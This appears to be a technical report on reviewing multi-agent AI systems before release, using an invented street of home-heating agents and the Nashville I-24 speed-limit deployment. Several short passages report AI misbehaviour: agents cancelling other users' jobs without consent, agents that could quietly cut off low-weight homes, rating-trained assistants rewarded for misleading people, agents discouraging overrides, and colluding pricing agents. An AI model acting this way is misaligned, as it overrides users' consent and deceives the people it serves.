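Suppose three invented households share an electric boiler that can heat up at night, in the morning or in the evening. They score the options out of 10:

| | Night | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household A | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Household B | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Household C | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Average | 4.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 |

The morning has the highest average score, but the night wins under majority choice, beating each alternative by two households to one. A pooled Bradley-Terry model would also rank the night first, because the night wins four of its six comparisons, against three for the morning and two for the evening. In these comparisons, household C's zero counts for no more than household A's one-point preference.

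Averaging assumes that a point means the same in every home, but scores inferred from choices have no common scale. If household A kept its ranking but reported scores of 10, 3 and 0, the averages would become 5.7, 5.0 and 4.3, and the night would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that contributors who understand a pooling rule can steer the result by how they label. Although averaging looks kinder here, it also hides who loses out, since a plan scored 9, 9 and 0 ties with the morning's three sixes.

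The Borda rule has a different weakness, which is that splitting one option into several similar ones can change the result. Suppose the supplier splits "morning" into 6.00, 6.05 and 6.10, and every household slightly prefers the earlier of any two. If an option gets one point for each option that a household ranks below it, the night now gets 8 points and the 6.00 start gets 9. The pooled choice changes even though no household has changed its preference between night and morning. A reviewer should therefore ask how the developer chose the options that people compared.

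### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem covers rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No such rule can accept every possible set of rankings, always return a consistent order, and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people order those two.
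- No one person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting can produce an inconsistent group ranking. If household A ranks night, morning, evening, household B ranks morning, evening, night, and household C ranks evening, night, morning, then night beats morning, morning beats evening and evening beats night, each by two to one. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that any rule that meets Arrow's conditions other than consistency will, for some set of rankings, produce a loop through all the options, so the group ranking contains no information.

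The theorem leaves several ways out, each at a price:

- Restrict the question. If people are choosing a temperature and each likes settings less the further they are from one favourite, the median favourite works. With favourites of 17, 19 and 23°C the answer is 19, and the third person gains nothing by claiming to want 30.
- Let other options affect the order of X and Y, as the Borda rule does, and accept the trouble with near-duplicates.
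- Choose by lottery. In the loop above each option gets a one-in-three chance, which on a nightly schedule amounts to taking turns. Halpern and colleagues report that lotteries of this kind have essentially the best worst-case guarantee for total welfare among rules that see only anonymous comparisons.
- Use scores instead of rankings and defend a common scale. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concedes that Arrow's conditions do not transfer directly to averaged rewards, but argues that no way of combining differing preferences is free of value judgements.
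- Protect whoever does worst. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes earlier work that learns a mixture of rewards and maximises the result for the worst-served group. In the boiler example this picks the morning, whose lowest score is 6. It also needs comparable scores.

None of these is correct for every deployment. Reviewers should check that a named person chose one and can explain the choice, because otherwise the training objective determines it by default.

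A learned reward can also fail when nobody disagrees. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) recounts a result showing that a well-trained linear reward can score option b above option a even when every person prefers a. Such a reward uses the same few parameters for all options, so fitting the many comparisons about price, for example, can push an unrelated pair into the wrong order. The developer can easily check for this by listing the pairs on which all the recorded households agree and counting how many the model reverses.

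### Learning several value systems

A supplier could also learn a few compromises instead of one. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, separate what a value means from how much it matters. They assume, for example, that people nearly agree on which of two recordings shows more safety but differ in the weight they give to safety. Each person compares recordings once for each value and once overall. The algorithm learns one reward function per value for the whole society, groups people with similar weights and trains a policy for each group. People then compare the new policies' behaviour, and the algorithm adjusts the reward functions, groups and policies again.

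The experiments used programs in place of people. In a simulated burning building, 15 firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The learned groups, usually four, reproduced 97 per cent of the comparisons the researchers had held back. In a driving task with 28 drivers and three values, the figure was 91 per cent. An existing method without the grouping step reached 92 per cent in the firefighting task and 89 per cent in the driving task.

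Several weaknesses matter for a street of households. The learned meaning of "comfort" in the driving task matched only 75 per cent of the drivers' judgements, compared with 88 or 89 per cent for the other two values. Fewer than half of the firefighter groups' policies lay exactly on the best available trade-off. Each firefighter also answered 300 questions before the live questions began, far more than most households would tolerate. The 97 per cent figure is an average, so a reviewer should ask for the figure for the household that the groups fit worst.

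### One agent each, or one for everyone

Agents can learn each household's wishes correctly and still serve the street poorly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The study ran up to five language models through 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, normally 20 times each. In these settings, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers shared a queue for releasing code, patients shared a full clinic calendar, and groups shared a food order or a booking.

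The table gives scores for Anthropic's models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic row is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time while the patient they displaced got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
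|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Release queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the food orders and bookings, one user made a special request, and the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams, whose agents could exchange messages. Without messages, the computing-budget scores fell to 7 and 2 per cent. The drop in scores is more worrying for the street, because the invented home agents can't exchange messages either.

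Paliskara and colleagues found that the causes varied by setting. As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted dropped from 66 to 10 per cent. In the bookings, another agent often completed the order before receiving the special request.

In defence of personal agents, simple changes closed much of the gap with the single agent. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams to 95 per cent, well above the single agent. In the computing tests, adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value put teams of four and eight ahead of the single agent, but not teams of sixteen. When the researchers reran failed bookings with a rule that blocked payment until the paying agent had read its messages, the agents honoured the request in 73 per cent of the Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without the rule.

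Users also don't hire agents to raise the group score. Some models' agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent four to seven times per run, and the runs with such interference usually scored higher. Agents managing the homes on a street could similarly raise total comfort by quietly switching off the homes whose comfort counts least toward the total.

A single agent must also see everyone's requests. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, a project page by researchers at Stanford and other universities, lists private information and conflicting goals among the difficulties of serving many people at once. A street with competing suppliers may also have no single agent that serves everyone.

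Separate agents can sometimes avoid collisions without a coordinator. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could together complete eight requests if they spread out well across services. If the agents chose independently using the same probabilities, they would average at most 7.4 completed requests. In two models, giving each agent in a group a different number worked markedly better than giving all nine the same number, although how often the agents chose each service overall hardly changed.

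For the invented street, it seems best to divide the work between the homes' agents and a coordinator. Each agent would keep its household's preferences private and send the coordinator only how much energy the home needs and by when. The coordinator would allocate the line's capacity by a published rule, without needing the reasons for each request.

### Agents that change the preferences they measure

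An agent that learns people's preferences also influences the choices it learns from. Suppose an agent lets a living room fall to 18°C every evening in November. The household overrides it at first, then buys thicker jumpers or gives up. By January the overrides have stopped, and the agent infers that the household likes 18°C. If its reward counts each override as a failure, training favours discouraging people from overriding it, even though nobody intended that.

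*Aggregation* has a similar example about a smart pantry. A person eats crisps whenever they are within reach, so the system infers a preference for crisps, but the person would have liked to eat better.

The most relevant recent evidence concerns people's judgements more than their tastes. According to *RLHS* (2025), someone who rates an AI assistant's advice straight away is rating a prediction of how things will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Training on such ratings can therefore reward an assistant for misleading people. The paper proposes simulating the outcome before asking for the rating, and models trained this way served users' underlying interests better. A home agent could avoid the need for a simulation by asking in the morning about last night's temperature.

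Nobody appears to have measured whether home-energy agents change the temperatures people prefer, but a supplier could. It would ask all households for their preferred temperatures before installing the agents, leave a random tenth of homes on their old schedules for the winter, and ask everyone again in spring. If preferences changed only in the homes with agents, the agents probably caused the change.

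Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty with the same effect. These bans apply whether or not the Act classes a system as high-risk. A slow drift towards 18°C would probably fall outside them, unless, for example, the agent exploited an elderly person's confusion about the controls and left them dangerously cold. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no threshold of significant harm, so it is more likely to cover an app that hides the button for more heat.

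### Correcting and withdrawing an inference

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an inferred preference is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. People can ask for a copy, have inaccurate data corrected and, in many circumstances, object to the processing or have the data erased. The right to take data to another provider covers only data that a person has provided, which regulators read as including observed behaviour but not conclusions drawn from it. A household changing supplier could therefore take its thermostat history but not the preferences an agent had learned from it.

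Some inferences need stronger protection. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal sensitive facts can count as sensitive data, so a heating pattern that suggests someone in the home is ill might qualify. Consent at installation would not make every later use appropriate. *Aggregation* sets out the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's test, which considers who sends the information, whom it concerns, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. Sending room temperatures to a heating supplier passes easily, while forwarding them to a landlord probably fails.

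Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. This makes correcting an agent's inferences harder than it sounds. A household can judge a statement that the agent will let the bedroom fall to 16°C to save 40 cents, but it can do little with a "comfort weight" of 0.62. If the household disagrees, its stated wish should override the inference, and the agent should not relearn the old answer from the same data.

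Withdrawal has to cover everything a household's choices influenced. Deleting the household's records and resetting its agent does not remove the effect of those choices on any model the supplier trained on pooled data, so the reviewer should ask when the supplier will retrain that model. Other agents may also have adapted their policies to the household's old behaviour. If 50 households withdraw in the same week and their agents all return to one default schedule, they add 100 kW in the same hour. The supplier should vary the default between homes and test a mass withdrawal before release.

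## Judging whether the simulation evidence is good enough

A supplier that wants to test a mass withdrawal, or the coldest night in ten years, before release can only do so in a simulator. The approver then has to judge what a good result there is worth on the real street. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, express the simulation gap of a policy π as the difference between two scores:

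G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π)

Here ψ is any measure of performance, applied in the same way in the simulator and in the real setting. The engineers of the Interstate 24 speed-limit system could measure the gap once their agents were running on the road, but before release nobody has the real-world score, so a reviewer has to estimate the gap from its causes. The gap also depends on the choice of ψ. If ψ is the average household's bill, the gap on the invented street could be close to zero even in a year when the line overloads twice.

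### Where the gap comes from

Da and colleagues trace the gap to four elements of the decision problem: observations, actions, transitions (how the setting changes after an action) and rewards. Groups of agents add at least three more sources, listed in the last three rows of the table.

| Source of the gap | What the simulator assumes | What happens on the invented street |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Sensor readings are complete and exact | A thermostat hangs in the sun and reads 2°C too high |
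| Action | Commands take full effect at once | A heater responds two minutes late or not at all |
| Transition | The simulated setting reacts as the real one does | An old house loses heat faster than the simulated one |
| Reward | The score includes everything that matters | The reward covers comfort and bills but not the clinic's supply |
| Unfamiliar partners | All the agents trained together | A neighbour's agent comes from another supplier |
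| Timing between agents | All the agents act at the same moment | Some agents receive tomorrow's prices ten minutes late |
| Changing population | The number and type of agents stay fixed | A 201st home joins, and thirty households buy electric cars |

These sources can compound one another, because a late action changes the outcome and therefore the reward. Some also grow after release, and *Position* (2026) lists worn hardware and changing goals among the reasons.

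The same four elements apply to personal assistants. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an assistant called software tools for users writing in different languages. Switching from English to Chinese raised the error rate of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in Chinese words where the tool accepted only English.

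Developers usually address differences between the simulator and the real setting through domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's properties during training so that the real setting looks like one more variation. Too much variation can destabilise training or produce overcautious agents. A reviewer should ask which properties the developer varied and how widely, because varying the outdoor temperature, for example, does not prepare an agent for a neighbour's unfamiliar software.

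### Robots that fell out of step

In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained teams of small mobile robots to build structures from blocks and folding ramps. In the training simulator, each robot chooses an action, the simulator carries out all the actions at once, and the robots choose again. Physical robots take longer to start from a standstill than to keep rolling, and longer to turn than to go straight, so they finish at different times. A robot that is still busy completes its current action before accepting a new one, so the others face arrangements of robots and blocks that never came up in training.

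Zhao and colleagues measured the damage in a second, slower simulator in which each action has its own duration. In one task, the robots worked together to build the letters TPX. In the other, two teams competed to finish a two-storey structure, with enough blocks for only one team to succeed. The success rate for the second task is the share of contests that either team won. The table gives success rates in per cent.

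| Training method | Letters, training simulator | Letters, realistic simulator | Contest, training simulator | Contest, realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.9 | 46.7 | 72.8 | 43.3 |
| With random stops | 90.0 | 50.0 | 73.3 | 46.7 |
| With unfamiliar starting situations | 98.5 | 66.7 | 75.7 | 53.3 |
| With both | 99.4 | 76.7 | 72.1 | 66.7 |

The random stops replaced 30 per cent of actions to imitate commands that fail. For the unfamiliar starting situations, Zhao and colleagues ran the trained agents in the realistic simulator, saved some of the situations the agents got into, and retrained the agents from those points.

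A reviewer who saw only the training simulator's scores would have had no warning. In the contest, those scores hardly differ among the four methods, and the lowest belongs to the method that did best in the realistic simulator.

The realistic scores are rough because each comes from only 30 episodes. The 95 per cent interval around 76.7, for example, runs from about 59 to 88. Zhao and colleagues also took the retraining situations from the simulator they then used for testing, which may make the method look better than it is. They call the results "sim-to-real", but both environments are simulators. They demonstrated the tasks on physical robots but give no success rates for them. In both simulators and on the physical robots, a robot would enter the rival team's area with a block and get in the way, so aggressive behaviour can evidently carry over even when cooperation does not.

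Network delays can have a similar effect. *CALF* (2026) points out that simulation research concentrates on physics and images, and that a policy trained with perfect timing may fail with a 100-millisecond lag even if the physics is exact. In *IDEA* (2026), the agents exchange messages to synchronise their actions in real use, but the invented home agents cannot.

On the street, small delays might help, because the overload happened when every agent started in the same hour. They would do harm if the agents had learned to take turns, since a few late starts could put two groups on the line at once. The developer should therefore test whether delays reduce the overload or make it worse, and include the case where all the agents reconnect at once after an internet failure.

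### An agent that could not cope with a camera

Observation gaps can be just as severe, as a single-agent benchmark showed. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) used a standard algorithm to train an agent to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. In simulation, the agent received images directly from the game software. In a second setup, it watched the game through a camera pointed at a screen. A third setup added an emulated keyboard and no longer paused the game while the agent chose its next move.

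On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human player, the agent trained in simulation scored 11.6 in simulation, 0.006 with the camera and 0.02 in the full setup. The camera image was slightly darker, blurred and distorted, which would not stop a person from playing.

Training on the real inputs worked better, but it was slow and the results were fragile. Ten million training steps took 0.3 days in simulation, 8.2 days with the camera and 19.1 days in the full setup. The agents scored 0.65 with the camera and 0.49 in the full setup. When Zhou and colleagues moved the cropped camera image up by five pixels, both agents' scores dropped to about 0.02.

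This was one game, with one trained agent per setup and no domain randomisation, so the benchmark shows what happens without precautions. It also can't show how much the delays would have harmed the simulation-trained agent, because the camera alone had already reduced that agent's score to almost nothing. The five-pixel test is probably the most useful part for a reviewer, because it is easy to copy. On the invented street, the developer could add 1°C to every thermostat reading, drop one reading in twenty, or deliver the prices late, and then see how the line's load changes. If a small disturbance causes a collapse, the policy depends on details of the simulator that the street will not reproduce.

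### Pairing agents that trained separately

Cross-play testing measures how agents cope with unfamiliar partners. The developer trains several sets of agents separately, then pairs agents from different sets without letting them learn further. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) describes the usual protocol, which runs every pairwise combination. The developer then compares the cross-play scores with self-play scores, which agents get with their training partners.

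Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a simple game to show how agents that score well with their training partners can fail with new ones. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Agents from separate runs usually settle on different levers and match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The 0.9 lever scores lower in training, but it is the only one that agents from separate runs can both single out.

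Their main test used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Agents trained with a leading method of the time scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from separate training runs. In one pairing, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner understood it as an instruction to play a card. Shuffling the colour labels during training, so that agents could not build private codes on them, raised the score between agents from separate runs to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predicted which cards were playable raised it to 22.07.

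A recent follow-up study found a much smaller problem. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents still coordinate when their training code differs in the ways that different programmers' code would. They trained 176 policies to play Yokai, a cooperative game, using 22 versions of the code, all with Hu and colleagues' shuffling method. Pairs from the same version scored 4.89 on average and pairs from different versions scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

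This is encouraging for suppliers that agree on a training method, but competing suppliers may not agree on one. Wolski and colleagues also discarded 11 of the 22 versions because the agents played too poorly even with their own partners. A network operator can't discard a poor product that a household has already bought.

Good cross-play scores between agents trained by one method may also be a poor guide to how those agents will do with other partners. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play with two agents. The one trained by ordinary self-play averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point, but 9.15 with people. The one trained with shuffled labels averaged 15.75 with people. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) likewise argues that cross-play within one method is not a rigorous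 test, and describes a stricter one that pairs each agent with 40 agents from four other training methods.

Home agents that were not trained together can overload a street's power line even though they never communicate. Suppose two suppliers each train a fleet to spread its heating over two hours. In supplier A's fleet, even-numbered homes start at 1 a.m. and odd-numbered homes at 2 a.m. Supplier B's fleet does the opposite. If the whole street uses one supplier, it draws 200 kW in each hour, which is under the line's 250 kW limit. But even-numbered homes are often all on one side of the road. If A signs up the even side and B the odd side, all 200 homes start at 1 a.m. and draw 400 kW. If households chose their suppliers at random, only about one arrangement in 3,000 would overload the line, so testing a few hundred random mixes would probably miss the problem. The tests should also include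 the ways households actually end up with suppliers, such as by side of the street, by landlord or by block of flats.

Cross-play soon requires a lot of simulation. If three suppliers each have four live versions, there are 12 policies and, counting each policy with itself, 12 × 13 / 2 = 78 pairings. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) averaged 1,000 runs for each pair. Doing the same here would take 78,000 simulated evenings. Each replacement version adds 12 new pairings, so if every supplier replaces one version a month, the tester has 432 new pairings to run each year. Pairwise tests also don't cover streets where all three suppliers have customers. Testing one version from each supplier together would add 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations.

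The computing is probably affordable. Getting rival companies to hand over working copies of their policies will be harder, and they are more likely to give them to the network operator or an independent laboratory than to each other. The reviewer should look at the worst pairing as well as the average, because the policies that meet on a particular street may be the ones that work worst together.

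### What a thousand clean evenings prove

Suppose the developer simulates the whole street for 1,000 evenings and the line never overloads. If each evening has the same independent chance p of an overload, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / 1000 ≈ 3/1000

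Statisticians call this the rule of three, because for any large number n of clean trials the bound is about 3/n. A bound of 3/1,000 per evening comes to 1.1 overloads over 365 evenings, so the clean record does not rule out roughly one overload a year. Lowering the bound to one overload in ten years takes about 11,000 clean evenings, which is feasible in a simulator but would take 30 years on the street.

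Trials have to be counted by evening, because the homes share the same weather and prices and tend to fail together. If 200 homes run for 1,000 evenings without a failure, that counts as 1,000 clean trials, not 200,000.

The choice of evenings to simulate also matters. If the street has 20 very cold evenings a year, 1,000 evenings drawn evenly from the calendar include only about 55 very cold ones. Even if none of the simulated evenings has an overload, the chance of one on a very cold evening could still be as high as about 5 per cent. If overloads happen only in extreme cold, simulating 1,000 very cold evenings is a much better use of the same computing time. If none of those has an overload, the upper bound falls to 0.3 per cent per very cold evening, or about one overload in 17 years.

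A passing result is weaker evidence if the developer tested many policies to get it. A policy that overloads the line on an average of 3 evenings in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of completing a 1,000-evening test without an overload. If a developer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes and can be submitted is 64 per cent. The reviewer should ask how many versions the developer tested and have someone rerun the chosen one on new evenings.

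These bounds describe the real street only if the simulated evenings resemble real ones. One way to check is to train a classifier to tell the two apart. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) did this with computer-generated traffic scenes for Singapore. The classifier scored 0.993 at separating generated scenes from recorded ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.501 at separating two sets of recorded scenes. In a typical generated scene, every vehicle was moving at the start, compared with half in a typical recorded scene, and the typical distance to the nearest vehicle was 124 metres, compared with 27 in recorded scenes.

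The agents trained on those scenes still drove better in Singapore than agents that had practised only in Boston. Training scenes don't have to be typical, but test scenes do, at least if the developer wants to estimate a failure rate from a test record with no failures. The study also varied the assumed traffic density. Moderate errors made almost no difference, but large ones clearly lowered the success rate, so a developer should rerun the street's tests with more homes and with fewer.

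On a new street, the classifier check can test only part of the simulation. Records from before installation can confirm the simulated weather and heat loss, but they include no evenings when 200 agents responded to the same prices.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) adopts this definition and sets out how to build a case for a machine-learning component. For the invented street, the top claim might be that the agents overload the line no more than once in ten years. It would depend on several smaller claims:

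- The simulated evenings match the street's records of weather, heat loss and other load.
- The exact policy up for release caused no overload in 11,000 such evenings.
- The load stays under the limit when the agents share the line with every other policy in use there.
- Someone repeats the tests when the number of homes or the mix of suppliers changes.

The last claim is a promise about the future, so the evidence for it would be the agreement between the supplier and the network operator, which no simulation can replace.

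*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the guidance to agents that learn by trial and error. The adapted version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. A failure at any stage can send the developer back to an earlier one. Because these agents generate their own data, the data stage produces separate plans for training, internal testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it, which protects against trying 20 versions on a known test. The simulator has to reproduce real dynamics, cover the whole operating environment and supply inputs like those the deployed system will receive.

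Their worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions. In the developers' 1,000 random trials, it reached the goal 60.2 per cent of the time, averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and stayed within the collision limit. It also met all three requirements across 500 random trials run by the verification team. The team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6 per cent and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements.

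Even the first pass was weaker than it looked. With 1,000 trials, the 95 per cent interval around 60.2 per cent runs from about 57 to 63, so the true success rate could easily be below the required 60. The 20-step limit applies to every mission, but Imrie and colleagues compared it with an average, which can be below 20 even when many missions exceed it. The formulas they print for a further mathematical check also swap the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal. Taken literally, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions. This is presumably a mistake in the text, but it is a good reason to read the requirements in a safety case as closely as the results.

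AMLAS-RL comes closest to the guidance that an approver of learning agents needs, but its example has only one vehicle and runs only in simulation. The approver has to add the claims about how agents behave as a group.

### When to refuse release

A mediocre score for comfort or savings is a commercial problem. These findings should make a reviewer refuse release:

- The developer tested the agents only one at a time, or only with partners from the same training run when other suppliers' agents already share the line.
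- The tests produced an overload or another harmful pattern, like the collusion that researchers have found among simulated pricing agents, and the developer can't show that an error in the simulator caused it. Hirth's work on prices shows that such errors exist, but the developer has to demonstrate one.
- A small, realistic disturbance to readings or timing pushes the load over the limit.
- The clean record comes from mild evenings, or nobody has compared the simulated evenings with real records.
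- The policy up for release is not the one that passed, because the developer has retrained it since or it will keep learning in use without any limit on how far it can change.
- The developers saw the verification tests in advance, or won't say how many versions failed them.
- The safety case depends on a condition that nobody has the power to maintain, such as the street never having more than 200 agents.

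## Releasing the agents in stages: the Nashville motorway system

Agents that pass all of these checks have still only run in a simulator. The developer can learn how they behave in the real setting by giving them more influence in stages, starting with live data and only later letting their decisions take effect. The fullest public record of such a release comes from Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how learned agents came to set the speed limits on 17 miles of the motorway. Each of the 67 agents controls one overhead gantry and picks a new limit every 30 seconds. About 160,000 vehicles use the road each day.

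### From eight simulated agents to 67 real ones

All the agents share one policy. Each observes the speed and density of traffic at its own gantry and at the next one back, plus the limit the agent ahead has just chosen. It then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The agents decide in turn, starting with the one furthest along the road, so each can fit its limit to the one drivers will meet next. The reward penalises high limits in congestion and favours a gradual slowdown before a queue.

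Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents on a simulated seven-mile stretch where traffic joining from a slip road caused a jam. They assumed that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs. They then tested the policy with 34 agents on a simulated copy of the 17-mile westbound side, with several bottlenecks and different rates of compliance. The simulated tests did not cover the eastbound side, where the policy now also runs.

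In an earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the team measured the simulation gap. They took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and 1,000 from the westbound rush hour on each of ten real days. They then calculated the Wasserstein distance (the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another) between every pair of samples. The simulated runs were nearly identical. The real days differed from one another, but they differed more from the simulated runs. One known difference is that the simulated sensors reported every minute and the real ones every 30 seconds.

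Zhang and colleagues call the policy robust to this mismatch because the safety guards rarely had to correct it. But the guards check only whether a limit obeys the rules, and one that does can still be a poor choice. The paper also doesn't say what distance would have been too large, so a reviewer should get the developer to commit to a maximum before the distance is measured.

Training on recordings of the real road can narrow the gap. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) trained cruise controllers for cars by replaying journeys recorded on the same motorway in a one-lane simulator. The training included the safety guard, a fixed rule that brakes hard if the car is within about six seconds of a collision. The policy loses reward whenever the rule is triggered. The speed-limit team added its guards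 after training, so its policy never learned to avoid triggering them. The cruise controllers' fuel saving of over 15 per cent comes from simulation, so it doesn't show that this approach works better on the road.

### The open-loop trial

From 1 January to 8 March 2024, the speed-limit policy ran in an open-loop trial. It received live data from the road's radar sensors, and the software recorded its decisions without posting them. An older program with fixed rules set the real signs. When the recorded behaviour was unsatisfactory, the team adjusted the guards and tried again.

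An open-loop trial can reveal software crashes, strange responses to real sensor readings and speed limits that break the rules. It also tests part of the interaction between agents, because each one still receives its neighbour's choice. It can't show how drivers respond to the agents' speed limits, because the traffic is reacting to a different controller.

An open-loop trial would have caught the overload on the invented street. One street can't move the prices, so the agents would have recorded the same plans as in live use, and anyone could have added them up to find the 400 kW total without switching on a heater. The trial would reveal much less about preference learning, because a household can't override a decision that its agent never carried out.

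After the trial, Zhang and colleagues continued to release every new version of the software in stages. They use five environments. Vanderbilt University, which developed the agents, runs the development and testing environments and a mirror copy of the live system. The state's transport department runs the demonstration and live environments. Each new version runs on live data in the testing environment for about a month. The team then connects it to the traffic centre's software and works through an acceptance checklist before releasing the new version. By December 2024, 16 releases had gone through this process.

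Those releases refined the speed-limit program and added functions and data feeds, so approving the policy once would have covered only a small part of what changed. One of the safety guards also changed between the two papers.

### One pass through the safety guards

Four rules limit what the signs can show:

- **Step-down.** A sign may show at most 10 mph more than the next sign ahead. The software removes higher options before the policy chooses, a technique called invalid action masking.
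- **Speed matching.** If the policy picks 30, or picks 70 in dense traffic, the software substitutes the measured traffic speed, rounded up to the next ten. The step-down rule still applies.
- **Local maximum.** No sign may exceed the permanent limit for its stretch of road, or a temporary one set for roadworks.
- **Single high readings.** If one sign shows a higher limit than both its neighbours, the software lowers it to the higher of the two.

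The table shows an invented case with five signs. Drivers pass sign A first and reach a queue after sign E. All figures are in mph.

| Sign | Traffic speed | Policy's choice | After speed matching | After local maximum | Posted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 70 | 70 | 55 | 55 |
| B | 58 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| C | 44 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 36 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| E | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

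The software starts at E, where the policy picks 30, so the limit at D can be at most 40. At C the policy picks 30 again, but traffic is moving at 44, so speed matching raises the limit to 50. At A the road is clear and the policy picks 70, which the local maximum cuts to 55. Sign B now shows 60 between a 55 and a 50, so the last rule lowers it to 55.

In the 2024 version, the last rule used the lower neighbouring limit, which would have put 50 on sign B. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the change, but the older rule could create the fault it was meant to remove. Given limits of 40, 60, 50 and 40, it would cut the 60 to 40 and leave a single 50 between two 40s. The newer rule cuts the 60 to 50, which leaves a pair of 50s, as the rules allow.

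Guards can also interfere with each other. The software applies the local maximum after the step-down rule, so it may cut one sign from 70 mph to 55 while the sign before it stays at 70. The step-down rule covers only signs that warn of slower traffic, so this 15 mph drop may be legal where the permanent limit changes. The traffic centre's own software also checks every limit before posting it. A reviewer should still test the guards together, in the order they run.

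### How often the guards stepped in

The system made 34 million decisions in its first six months of closed-loop operation. Zhang and colleagues report that up to 98 per cent of the policy's decisions stood. The table gives the percentage in different conditions.

| | Signs with a 70 mph maximum | All signs |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 98.4 | 81.3 |
| Westbound, rush hour | 93.0 | 78.4 |
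| Eastbound, all day | 97.6 | 87.4 |
| Eastbound, rush hour | 86.5 | 84.4 |

Most of the difference between the columns is harmless. The policy was trained as though every sign could show 70, so the guard corrects it whenever the road is clear on stretches with a lower maximum. Across all the signs, the guards changed roughly five million decisions.

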